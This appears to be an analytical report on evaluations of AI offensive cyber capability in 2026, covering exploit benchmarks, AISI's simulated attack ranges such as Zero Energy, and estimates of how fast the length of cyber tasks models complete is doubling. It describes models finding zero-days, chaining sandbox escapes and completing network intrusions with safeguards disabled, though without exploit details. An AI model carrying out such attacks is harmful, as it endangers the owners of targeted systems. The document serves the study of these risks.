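On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%. If OpenAI used all 898 tasks, Astra solved about 380, well above the 239 that all the models in the May experiments had solved between them. OpenAI removed the time limit, so the two counts aren't strictly comparable. Among Anthropic's models in OpenAI's comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, with 30.4% in a version with fewer safeguards.

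### Real systems with no planted flaw

FrontierCyber, from the security testing company Irregular, is closer to the test Heelan asked for. Its 226 challenges use current software and hardware that anyone can buy or download. The agent receives a goal, such as running code on a device, but nobody has planted a flaw or prepared a route to the goal. The agent may have to find a zero-day, or work out how to use a known flaw in a realistic setup. Unlike ExploitBench and ExploitGym, FrontierCyber tests discovery and exploit writing together.

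Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports September 2026 results in which Sol solved 34 challenges (15%) and Astra solved 86 (38%) on the same version of the benchmark.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are predictions, and they don't match the results very well. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The labels may reflect what people find difficult more than what models find difficult. We therefore can't assume that progress will follow the order of the labels, or use results on easier challenges to estimate when a model will first solve an Elite one.

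Astra's successes included a zero-day in a widely used database that would let an attacker on the network run commands on the server. It also found a flaw in an up-to-date mobile device that let an app change or delete text messages it only had permission to read. Another exploit ran code through a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had turned off the browser's content sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed a second exploit to escape it.

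### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, sets out levels of cyber ability that trigger stronger safeguards. A model reaches the highest level, Critical, if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack against well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

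OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including Sol, one level lower, at High. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the rating in terms close to the first condition, saying that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

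Besides benchmark scores, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests led by security experts. In one, Astra combined new flaws in a hardened browser into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In another, it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary account full control. These results are much stronger than a V8 exploit, because the browser attack also got through the outer defences that ExploitBench leaves out.

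Irregular, however, found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both findings could be right if the targets differed, or if OpenAI's experts gave the model more time or guidance. The findings leave open whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" systems, and how independently Astra worked. OpenAI had some reason to avoid the rating, since the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards.

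The rating is also weak evidence of whether progress is smooth or sudden. Two almost equally capable models get different labels if they fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so the move from High to Critical could reflect either a break in the trend or another ordinary step along a smooth curve.

### Finished on one test and far from finished on another

The same two models can appear close together or far apart, and Astra can appear to have mastered exploit writing or to fail at most of it.

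| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's score divided by Sol's |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% | 1.3 |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% | 1.4 |
| 20 recent V8 flaws | 5.5% or 11.5% | 39.0% | 7.1 or 3.4 |
| FrontierCyber, all levels | 15% | 38% | 2.5 |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% | Undefined |

The ratio for ExploitBench is low partly because Sol scored 78.5%, so no later model could score more than about 1.3 times as much. Scores on the recent V8 flaws had more room to differ, but there were only 20 flaws, so a few unusually easy or hard ones could change the ratio considerably. At the Elite level, both models could have improved a great deal and still solved nothing.

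Earlier benchmarks had the same problem. Epoch AI notes that the first comparisons of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview used tests on which both scored close to the maximum, and that the large gap between them became clear only after ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared. Four months later, Astra had reached the maximum on ExploitBench too. Astra has also reached the maximum on Irregular's own set of short challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, averaging 100% to Sol's 85%.

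FrontierCyber will probably last longer, but it uses current products. Vendors fix the flaws that models find, so a challenge can become harder between one model's test and the next. To measure growth over several years, Irregular would have to keep the old versions, run each new model on them, and make sure the model had not been trained on the published fixes.

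## Tests of whole attacks on simulated networks

Most tests of exploit writing end once the attacker controls a program or a single machine. A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model can attempt a whole intrusion. No model had finished either of AISI's first two ranges before April 2026. By December, two models had solved a much harder range in every run they completed, although nobody was defending it.

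### What a range adds to single tasks

Experts build AISI's ranges from computers, services and vulnerabilities, arranged so that each stage of the attack leads to the next. The model starts with access to the network, so a range mostly measures what an attacker can do after getting in.

AISI also uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each challenge tests one skill in isolation. On a range, the agent also has to plan, remember what it has learned and recover from mistakes. On the shop's network, it might find a password in an old backup file in the first hour and need it for a machine it discovers in the tenth.

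An agent can forget the password because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. In the standard setup that McFadyen and colleagues used, the model summarizes its earlier work whenever the record passes 130,000 tokens, and the summary replaces the original. If the agent leaves the password out of the summary and hasn't saved it elsewhere, it has to find it again.

The agent must also choose between routes without knowing which ones will work, and turn back when one fails. AISI's test software gave agents feedback only on whether they had reached the final goal, not on partial progress.

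### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in places such as factories and power stations.

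AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model had completed it. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps. The same Mythos Preview checkpoint solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, so it was much better at single hard tasks than at completing a whole attack.

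Much of Mythos Preview's six-step average lead over Opus 4.6 came from three complete runs. Those runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, which leaves about 18 for each of the other seven, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. This comparison is a little unfair to Mythos Preview, because it leaves out that model's three best runs but none of Opus 4.6's.

The first checkpoint could not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the office IT part of the network, so the result provides little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

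AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same number as the first Mythos Preview checkpoint.

Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to measure the gap between the two precisely. If the checkpoints were equally good, a difference as large as 3 complete runs against 6 would arise by chance about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely, but it could have been small. In a chain of 32 equally hard steps, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would raise the share of complete runs from 30% to 60%.

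### How far more tokens take an attack

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on these ranges. This total includes what the model reads and writes, and an agent rereads much of its record at every turn. McFadyen and colleagues treat 250 turns on a software benchmark as equivalent to about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn. At that rate, 100 million tokens would allow about 1,560 turns.

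On The Last Ones, models completed more steps on average as AISI raised the token budget, and the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. AISI also found that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets, perhaps because older models that get stuck use the extra tokens to repeat themselves, while newer ones are more likely to find another route.

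McFadyen and colleagues used data from five models on The Last Ones, including the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. To decide whether a model was still improving at the limit, they compared its score at the full budget with its score at half:

g = (score at 100 million − score at 50 million) / log10(2)

Here the score is the percentage of the 32 steps completed, and g estimates how many percentage points a tenfold increase in tokens would add. They counted a model as having levelled off if g was below 1. Of the five models, Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, and Mythos Preview, the newest, had levelled off. The other three were still improving.

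This definition of levelling off is very strict. With five runs per model, one extra step in one run raises the average score by 0.6 percentage points, which makes g about 2. A model could therefore count as "still improving" after gaining almost nothing from its last 50 million tokens. The two plateaus are more informative, because they mean practically no run gained even one step in the second half of its budget.

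The two models probably levelled off for different reasons. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, whereas Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average, though short of all 32 steps. Part of Mythos Preview's plateau was unavoidable, because runs that had completed every step could not improve further. The other runs were apparently stuck, and more tokens didn't help.

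An attacker whose agent is stuck this way may do better to start again than to continue. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 6 times in 10 would succeed at least once in two attempts 84% of the time, though attempts by the same model are rarely fully independent.

Extra tokens don't always help this much. When McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the budget on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, from 16 million to 30 million tokens, scores rose by only 0.3 percentage points. A long attack may offer more ways to use extra tokens, since an agent that fails on one machine can often try another.

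### Zero Energy

The Last Ones soon became so easy that it no longer distinguished the best models, and AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, helped review its security design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two main differences from The Last Ones: stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to the goal.

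AISI itself had placed the weaknesses in The Last Ones, so a way through certainly existed, but on Zero Energy a model had to find a route that the designers hadn't intended. The NCSC's reviewers had not found a complete route through Zero Energy, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes the range as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its Windows systems are separated into three groups, for corporate work, management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on the machines looks for malicious activity. The agent starts on one machine with network access but no login. To succeed, it must obtain the stored, scrambled form of the password belonging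 to the research group's main administrator, which would give it control of that group's Windows systems.

AISI gave the agents only this objective and no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up or download tools. The agents that succeeded guessed how the defences worked, tested those guesses, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen agents work like this on its earlier ranges.

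| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that solved the range | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra a few days before OpenAI released it in mid-November.

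Both Astra models solved every completed run, but GPT-6 Astra took nearly three times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra and cost about two and a half times as much.

Some headlines said that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the range in five hours. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median is a better guide to how long one attempt would take. But an attacker in a hurry could run twelve copies at once and stop the others as soon as one succeeded. If all twelve cost about the same per hour, the total would be roughly $600 to $700.

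### How Zero Energy differs from a real network

The most serious flaw in the test was the range's misconfigured router. AISI had meant the models to break into the outward-facing servers first, but the router let them reach protected internal servers directly from their starting machine, though still without passwords. AISI describes this as starting "from a position of assumed compromise".

The results are therefore much better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can get in. If the skipped stage had stopped half of the attempts, GPT-6 Astra would have had 5 or 6 successes instead of 11. AISI plans to correct the mistake and test starting positions both inside and outside the network.

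The other major limit is that no people or AI systems were watching for attacks. Protective software on the machines could block some actions automatically, but nobody investigated its warnings or shut the intruder out. A security team would have almost two days to notice an agent that needs 42.6 hours, and an agent that experiments with unfamiliar defences probably sets off many warnings. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said attacks like these would be detectable, but that this helps only if defenders react in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's shorter runs would leave them less time.

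AISI also had to turn off some Windows protections because they didn't work well inside the simulation. One of these was Credential Guard, which protects stored login secrets. The agents were trying to obtain a similar kind of secret, so turning off Credential Guard may have helped them, although it might not have blocked the routes they took. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, which left any flaws fixed since then open to attack.

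OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse were also turned off. This was reasonable for a test of ability, but someone using the public versions of these models would face refusals and monitoring.

Other differences from real networks may have made the range harder. It had no employees to trick and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in most organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports Haigh's view that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks. Haigh said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But Haigh thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help.

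The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. That is a fair description of the models' ability on this network, but not of their chances against a defended one, where a security team and the protections missing from this one could lower the success rate.

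### From no successful runs to all of them

The success rate on Zero Energy went from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, released about two months later in September. AISI had expected the range to last much longer. The jump looks like a discontinuity, but a threshold effect could produce the same result.

The runs on Zero Energy all use the same network, so they are not independent tests of a model's general ability. If every route to the goal passes through one difficult obstacle, a slight improvement in a model may take it from failing every time to succeeding every time. We can't tell from AISI's count of successful runs whether Sol stopped just short of the goal or made hardly any progress. Partial progress is also harder to score because Zero Energy has no planted route, and so no fixed list of steps like the 32 in The Last Ones.

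The true change could also be smaller than AISI observed. A model with a 76% chance of success would still succeed in all 11 runs about one time in twenty. If Sol had ten attempts, a model with a 26% chance would fail all ten equally often. But even a rise from 26% to 76% would be large. If the risk of failure is constant throughout an attack, that rise requires a time horizon about five times as long, which is 2.3 doublings, or almost 11 months of progress at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months.

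This calculation favours a trend break only if the risk is spread evenly. If Sol failed mainly at one obstacle, a much smaller improvement could explain the result.

The token budget could also change which model appears to make the jump. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. If GPT-6 Astra cost the same per token, its median run used about 187 million. With the 100-million limit that AISI used on The Last Ones, GPT-6 Astra would then have failed most of its runs, and the jump would have appeared with GPT-6.2 Astra instead. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra uses tokens far more efficiently than Sol did, so Sol may also have failed some runs because its budget allowed too little work.

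AISI has so far reported results for three models from one company and plans to test models from others. If some of those released between July and September solve the range in a few runs out of ten, the change will look more gradual.

The jump between the same two models is less abrupt on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios from Irregular. The scenarios test whether a model can plan, adapt and recover when an intermediate step fails. Sol succeeded in 27% of attempts on average and GPT-6 Astra in 59%. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before.

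If Irregular weighted the scenarios equally, Astra averaged about 66% on the nine it could solve. Its perfect record on Zero Energy therefore doesn't mean it is reliable at long attacks in general.

Because CyScenarioBench averages over ten scenarios, a single obstacle has less influence on the score. Under the same assumption of constant risk, the rise from 27% to 59% equals 1.3 doublings, or about six months of progress. This is well above the two months between the releases, but much less than the estimate from Zero Energy. The estimate is rough, partly because average success over scenarios of unequal difficulty tends to rise more slowly than success on any one of them. The real gain in ability could therefore have been larger.

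In Irregular's short challenges, which test single tasks from simulated network attacks, Sol already scored 94% and Astra scored 100%. Since that left little room for improvement, Astra's progress on the long scenarios probably came more from completing harder individual steps or from better planning and recovery.

On Irregular's tests of evasion, however, Sol (51%) and Astra (52%) were almost equal. Neither AISI's results nor CyScenarioBench's average shows how much a security team would reduce Astra's advantage. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, and results from those would be a better guide to attacks on defended networks.

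## How fast the length of cyber tasks AI can complete is doubling

Researchers measure the rate of growth by estimating the time horizons of successive models from many separate tasks. A result on one cyber range can't give this rate because it shows only how a model did against one network. Published estimates of the doubling time for cyber tasks range from 4.7 to 9.8 months. For models released since 2024, the estimates are closer together, at about five to six months, but the newest models solve nearly all of the longest tasks, so the tests can no longer measure them well.

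### From human times to a doubling time

METR developed the method for software tasks, and the cyber studies use it too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. If nobody has finished a task under timed conditions, someone estimates its length.

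A model then attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Next, researchers fit a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. The fit chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

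80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The table shows two models that both have a 50% horizon of two hours.

| Task length | Success with β = 1 | Success with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% | 98% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 6% |

The 80% horizon is 30 minutes for the model with the shallow curve and an hour for the one with the steep curve. The gap between a real model's 50% and 80% horizons can be larger. On METR's software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than an hour.

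The last step is to plot each record-setting model's horizon, on a logarithmic scale, against its release date and fit a straight line. The slope of that line gives the doubling time.

A time horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the model works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance of completing every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

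Work that splits easily into independent pieces doesn't count as one long task. METR gives the example of searching a huge text for specific details, which many people or copies of a model could split between them. Searching thousands of files for vulnerabilities is similar, so a model could become much more useful at it without a longer time horizon.

### AISI's estimates

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate had risen from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. As of November, AISI estimated that this length was doubling roughly every eight months. The report called that figure an upper bound, so the true doubling time could be shorter.

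By February 2026, AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 months, using the 80% horizon. Some of that drop may come from measuring a later period rather than from growth speeding up since November. The chart behind the eight-month figure begins in early 2023, while the newer trend begins in late 2024, when companies started to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The change from a 50% to an 80% success rate probably matters less, since AISI's November estimate was eight months at both rates.

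Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI said in May that it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. Settling that question also requires evidence from other tests.

AISI tested whether the 4.7-month figure depended on any one model by leaving out each earlier model in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one of them. This test can't detect errors that affect all the models, such as a wrong figure for how long a human needs to complete a long task.

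METR's software results partly cross-check AISI's cyber results. From METR's data, AISI calculated that the length of tasks AI can complete with 80% success has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. The two sets aren't fully independent, because METR's tasks include some cybersecurity and both organisations test many of the same models. Still, their agreement makes it less likely that AISI's choice of tasks produced the fast growth.

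### How the token budget changes the trend

AISI's estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time comes from tests that limited agents to only 2.5 million tokens per task. In July, AISI found that across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task rose roughly in line with the time a human needs. One-minute tasks typically took thousands of tokens and one-hour tasks took millions, so a fixed token budget cuts off attempts at long tasks first.

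The token cap has little effect on an older model that would fail those tasks anyway, but it makes a newer model fail some that it could have completed. One recent model's 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. However, a task's length is only loosely related to the number of tokens it needs. Mythos Preview solved every task of eight hours or more within the smaller budget.

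This is why AISI found a steeper trend at 50 million tokens. A 60% steeper slope divides the doubling time by 1.6, which would shorten it from 4.7 months to 2.9. This is only a rough estimate, because the 60% figure is based on models released in the year to July, while the 4.7-month figure covers models from late 2024 to February.

AISI had published no newer doubling time by late October. Its December results on Zero Energy count completed runs and give no time horizon. *Think Fast* gives another estimate from after May and finds much slower growth, but it covers models that answer without writing out any reasoning. Their time horizon doubled about once a year. Adding tasks that take many turns shortened the doubling time to 319 days (interval 155 to 612). This suggests that much of the faster growth elsewhere comes from models getting better at using long written reasoning and tools, though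 the estimates also use different tasks.

### Lyptus Research and Sean Peters

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, published the other large cyber study in spring 2026. Its main result, which Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 452*, is a doubling time of 9.8 months for leading models released since 2019 and 5.7 months for those released since 2024. The study used 291 tasks and involved ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

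The horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to roughly three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026. That 360-fold increase is 8.5 doublings in seven years, or one every 9.9 months, which agrees with the published fit of 9.8 months. If the horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since the start of 2024, about 4.4 of those doublings happened in that period, and the other 4.1 took the previous five years, at about 14 months each. The 9.8-month figure would then be an average over a slow period and a fast one, and may not describe either well.

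With 10 million tokens instead of 2 million, GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, which equals ten months of progress at a doubling time of 5.7 months. But *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, reports that the researchers reran only the tasks the model had failed. A second try helps even without more tokens, so some of the increase may have come from the retry. If attempts were independent and β were 1, one retry with 2 million tokens would raise the 50% horizon from 3.1 to about 7.5 hours. The real effect of the retry was probably smaller, because attempts by one model tend to fail together.

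An earlier, smaller study, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks, with tasks that would take experts between half a second and 25 hours. The doubling time was about five months, and the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts six minutes.

Peters called the work a rough research note and later listed its main weaknesses: each model had one attempt per task, the human times relied heavily on help from AI, and all the longer tasks came from hacking competitions. Competition records often give the fastest team's time, which is much shorter than a typical expert would need. Replying to a comment about this, Peters agreed that it could help explain why the horizons were so much lower than METR's for software.

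The horizon's length is therefore much less certain than its growth rate. AISI put the 50% horizon at over an hour in mid-2025, at least ten times Peters's figure for about the same time. If a study underestimates how long every task takes humans by the same factor, it underestimates every horizon by that factor, but the doubling time doesn't change.

### What the doubling times imply

A horizon that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) in a year. The last column of the table shows how long the horizon would take to grow from the 3.1 hours that Lyptus measured in early 2026 to 40 hours, or one working week.

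| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Time to reach 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 30 months |
| 5.7 months | 4.3 times | 19 times | 21 months |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 34 times | 17 months |

Differences in doubling time that look modest after one year become large after two. Even AISI's range of 4.1 to 5.0 months, found by leaving out one model at a time, implies that task length would grow by a factor of between 28 and 58 in two years.

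Over a long period, the starting horizon matters less than the doubling time. If the true horizon is twice the measured one, AI reaches every later milestone one doubling time earlier, but an error in the doubling time shifts distant milestones more than near ones. For a milestone as close as 40 hours, both matter. If the starting horizon is 10.5 hours instead of 3.1, the waits in the table fall to 15, 11 and 9 months.

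These calculations assume that growth continues at the same rate. AISI says its exponential curve is an imperfect model of past results and not a prediction.

### When the tests run out of long tasks

The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert an estimated 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token cap.

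A logistic fit needs failures to find where success starts to fall. Suppose a tester has six tasks of about ten hours each and gives a model five attempts at each one. If β is 1, the true success rate on those tasks implies very different horizons:

| Success on ten-hour tasks | Failures expected in 30 attempts | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 22 hours |
| 95% | 1.5 | 48 hours |
| 99% | 0.3 | 248 hours |

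So a difference of about three failures changes the horizon elevenfold, which is equivalent to 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 4.7 months. With no failures, the data can't set an upper limit on the horizon. This is why AISI's upper error bars for the two models are so wide, and why it could not calculate horizons without the cap. The cap produces failures that the fit can use, but the resulting horizons understate what the models can do.

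Estimates at larger token budgets are also limited by the length of the test tasks. AISI's July estimate of 14 hours for the best models at 50 million tokens is longer than the longest task it had reported in May, so the estimate relies on extrapolating the fitted curve beyond the data.

METR has a similar problem. When it added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In a July note on measuring ability, METR (2026) argued that many benchmarks based on human performance stop being useful as models get very good.

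When a model nears the limit of what a task suite can measure, a few tasks can greatly change its estimated time horizon. When METR excluded the tasks it had made public, its estimate of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the drop came from five research-engineering tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the model is just good at that kind of work. AISI's six long cyber tasks could easily be unrepresentative too.

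The shape of the fitted curve can also make a model's 50% horizon fall when its results improve. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. The failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which pushed the 50% horizon further into long tasks, where there is little data. Across reasonable choices of curve, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

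### Errors in the human times

AISI timed experts on just over a third of its cyber tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It has only a few timings for the six longest tasks. METR had more long tasks, but its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

The time a task takes varies a lot from person to person. METR found that 80% of single timings were within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, while 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4.

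These errors can change the doubling time if they are larger for long tasks. Suppose the human times are right for six-minute tasks but twice as long as they should be for ten-hour tasks. A horizon that seems to have grown 100-fold, from six minutes to ten hours, has then grown only 50-fold. If the apparent doubling time was 4.7 months, the true one was 5.5 months.

Random errors in estimated task lengths can have a similar effect. The tasks with the longest estimates are more likely to have been overestimated, and only the best models can complete them. When METR used a statistical method to correct for this noise, its estimate of Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7 hours and 40 minutes. The correction made little difference for models before Opus 4.5. Noise can therefore inflate the newest models' horizons and make growth seem to accelerate.

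This correction is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. It also slightly raises the 80% horizon instead of lowering it. AISI uses the 80% horizon, so this kind of noise is a weaker reason to doubt AISI's trend than to doubt Lyptus's.

Horizon estimates also depend on the skill and motivation of the people models are compared with. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses a different, "intersection-based" horizon to judge when models reach human level. If well-rewarded people did about twice as well as METR's participants on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on that measure would be only 35.9 minutes. The estimated date at which models match humans would still move only from early to late 2026, because when the horizon grows this fast, even a very large error in its level can shift the date by less than a year.

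### The start date and the shape of growth

METR's software data show how much the doubling time depends on which models are included in the fit. In January 2026, METR compared its original tasks with a revised set.

| First year of models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6.4 months | 6.5 months |
| 2023 | 5.4 months | 4.3 months |
| 2024 | 3.6 months | 2.9 months |

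Measuring from 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time by more than half on the revised tasks. Changing the tasks also shortened the doubling time for recent years, because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR later corrected an error that had raised some recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the shortest doubling times are probably slightly too short.

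Falling doubling times like these could come from faster-than-exponential growth or from a single change of pace. Suppose the horizon doubled every 10 months until the end of 2023 and every 5 months after that. Measured up to the start of 2026, the average doubling time would fall from 7.8 months when measured from 2019 to 7.1 from 2021, 6.0 from 2023 and 5.0 from 2024.

The arrival of reasoning models, where AISI starts its trend, is a plausible cause for a single change in the growth rate. Companies produce these models with large amounts of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have grown about tenfold a year recently, compared with about threefold before 2024, and expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. While this training used a small share of a company's computing power, the company could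 expand it very quickly. If the training starts at 1% of the company's computing power and grows tenfold a year, within two years it uses as much as the company originally had in total. After that, it can grow only as fast as the company's total computing power.

The results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 don't fit well with a slowdown in early 2026, but they don't establish that acceleration is continuing. METR found that an exponential fitted its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. Most of the models that suggest acceleration came out after that period, so the comparison can't rule out a change since then.

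The period behind AISI's 4.7-month figure is too short to show whether the doubling time is shrinking. From late 2024 to February 2026, the horizon doubled fewer than four times. If four doublings took 5.2, 4.7, 4.2 and 3.8 months, each about a tenth shorter than the one before, total growth would be the same as with a steady doubling time of about 4.5 months, and the two curves would never differ by more than about 16%. Individual horizon estimates are far less precise than that. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

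## Whether the models of 2026 broke the earlier trend

The two models most likely to have broken the trend are Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. Mythos Preview was probably several months ahead of trend at writing exploits, but there is much less evidence that it was ahead at finding vulnerabilities. Astra improved greatly on OpenAI's previous model in some tests and hardly at all in others. Compared with the best earlier model from any company, its improvement may have been close to the earlier trend.

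### How Epoch AI measured Mythos Preview's lead

Epoch AI gathered results from about fifteen cyber benchmarks for its June 2026 analysis. Most, including ExploitBench, ExploitGym, CyberGym and AISI's ranges, test exploit writing or whole attacks. Only one, from Microsoft, tests defence, by asking models to read threat reports and write detection rules. Epoch AI took some scores from public leaderboards and AI companies' own documents, and read others off published charts.

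Few models had taken every test, so a simple average would have been misleading. Epoch AI instead adapted its general index of AI ability, which uses a method from exam scoring called item response theory. The method estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together. In its basic form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

where C is the model's ability, d is the test's difficulty and a sets how steeply scores rise with ability. Take a = 1 and two models whose abilities are 3 and 5 points above a test's difficulty. They score 95% and 99%, so they look almost equal. On a test that is 4 points harder, they score 27% and 73%. This is how ExploitBench and ExploitGym revealed a gap between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that older, nearly saturated tests had hidden.

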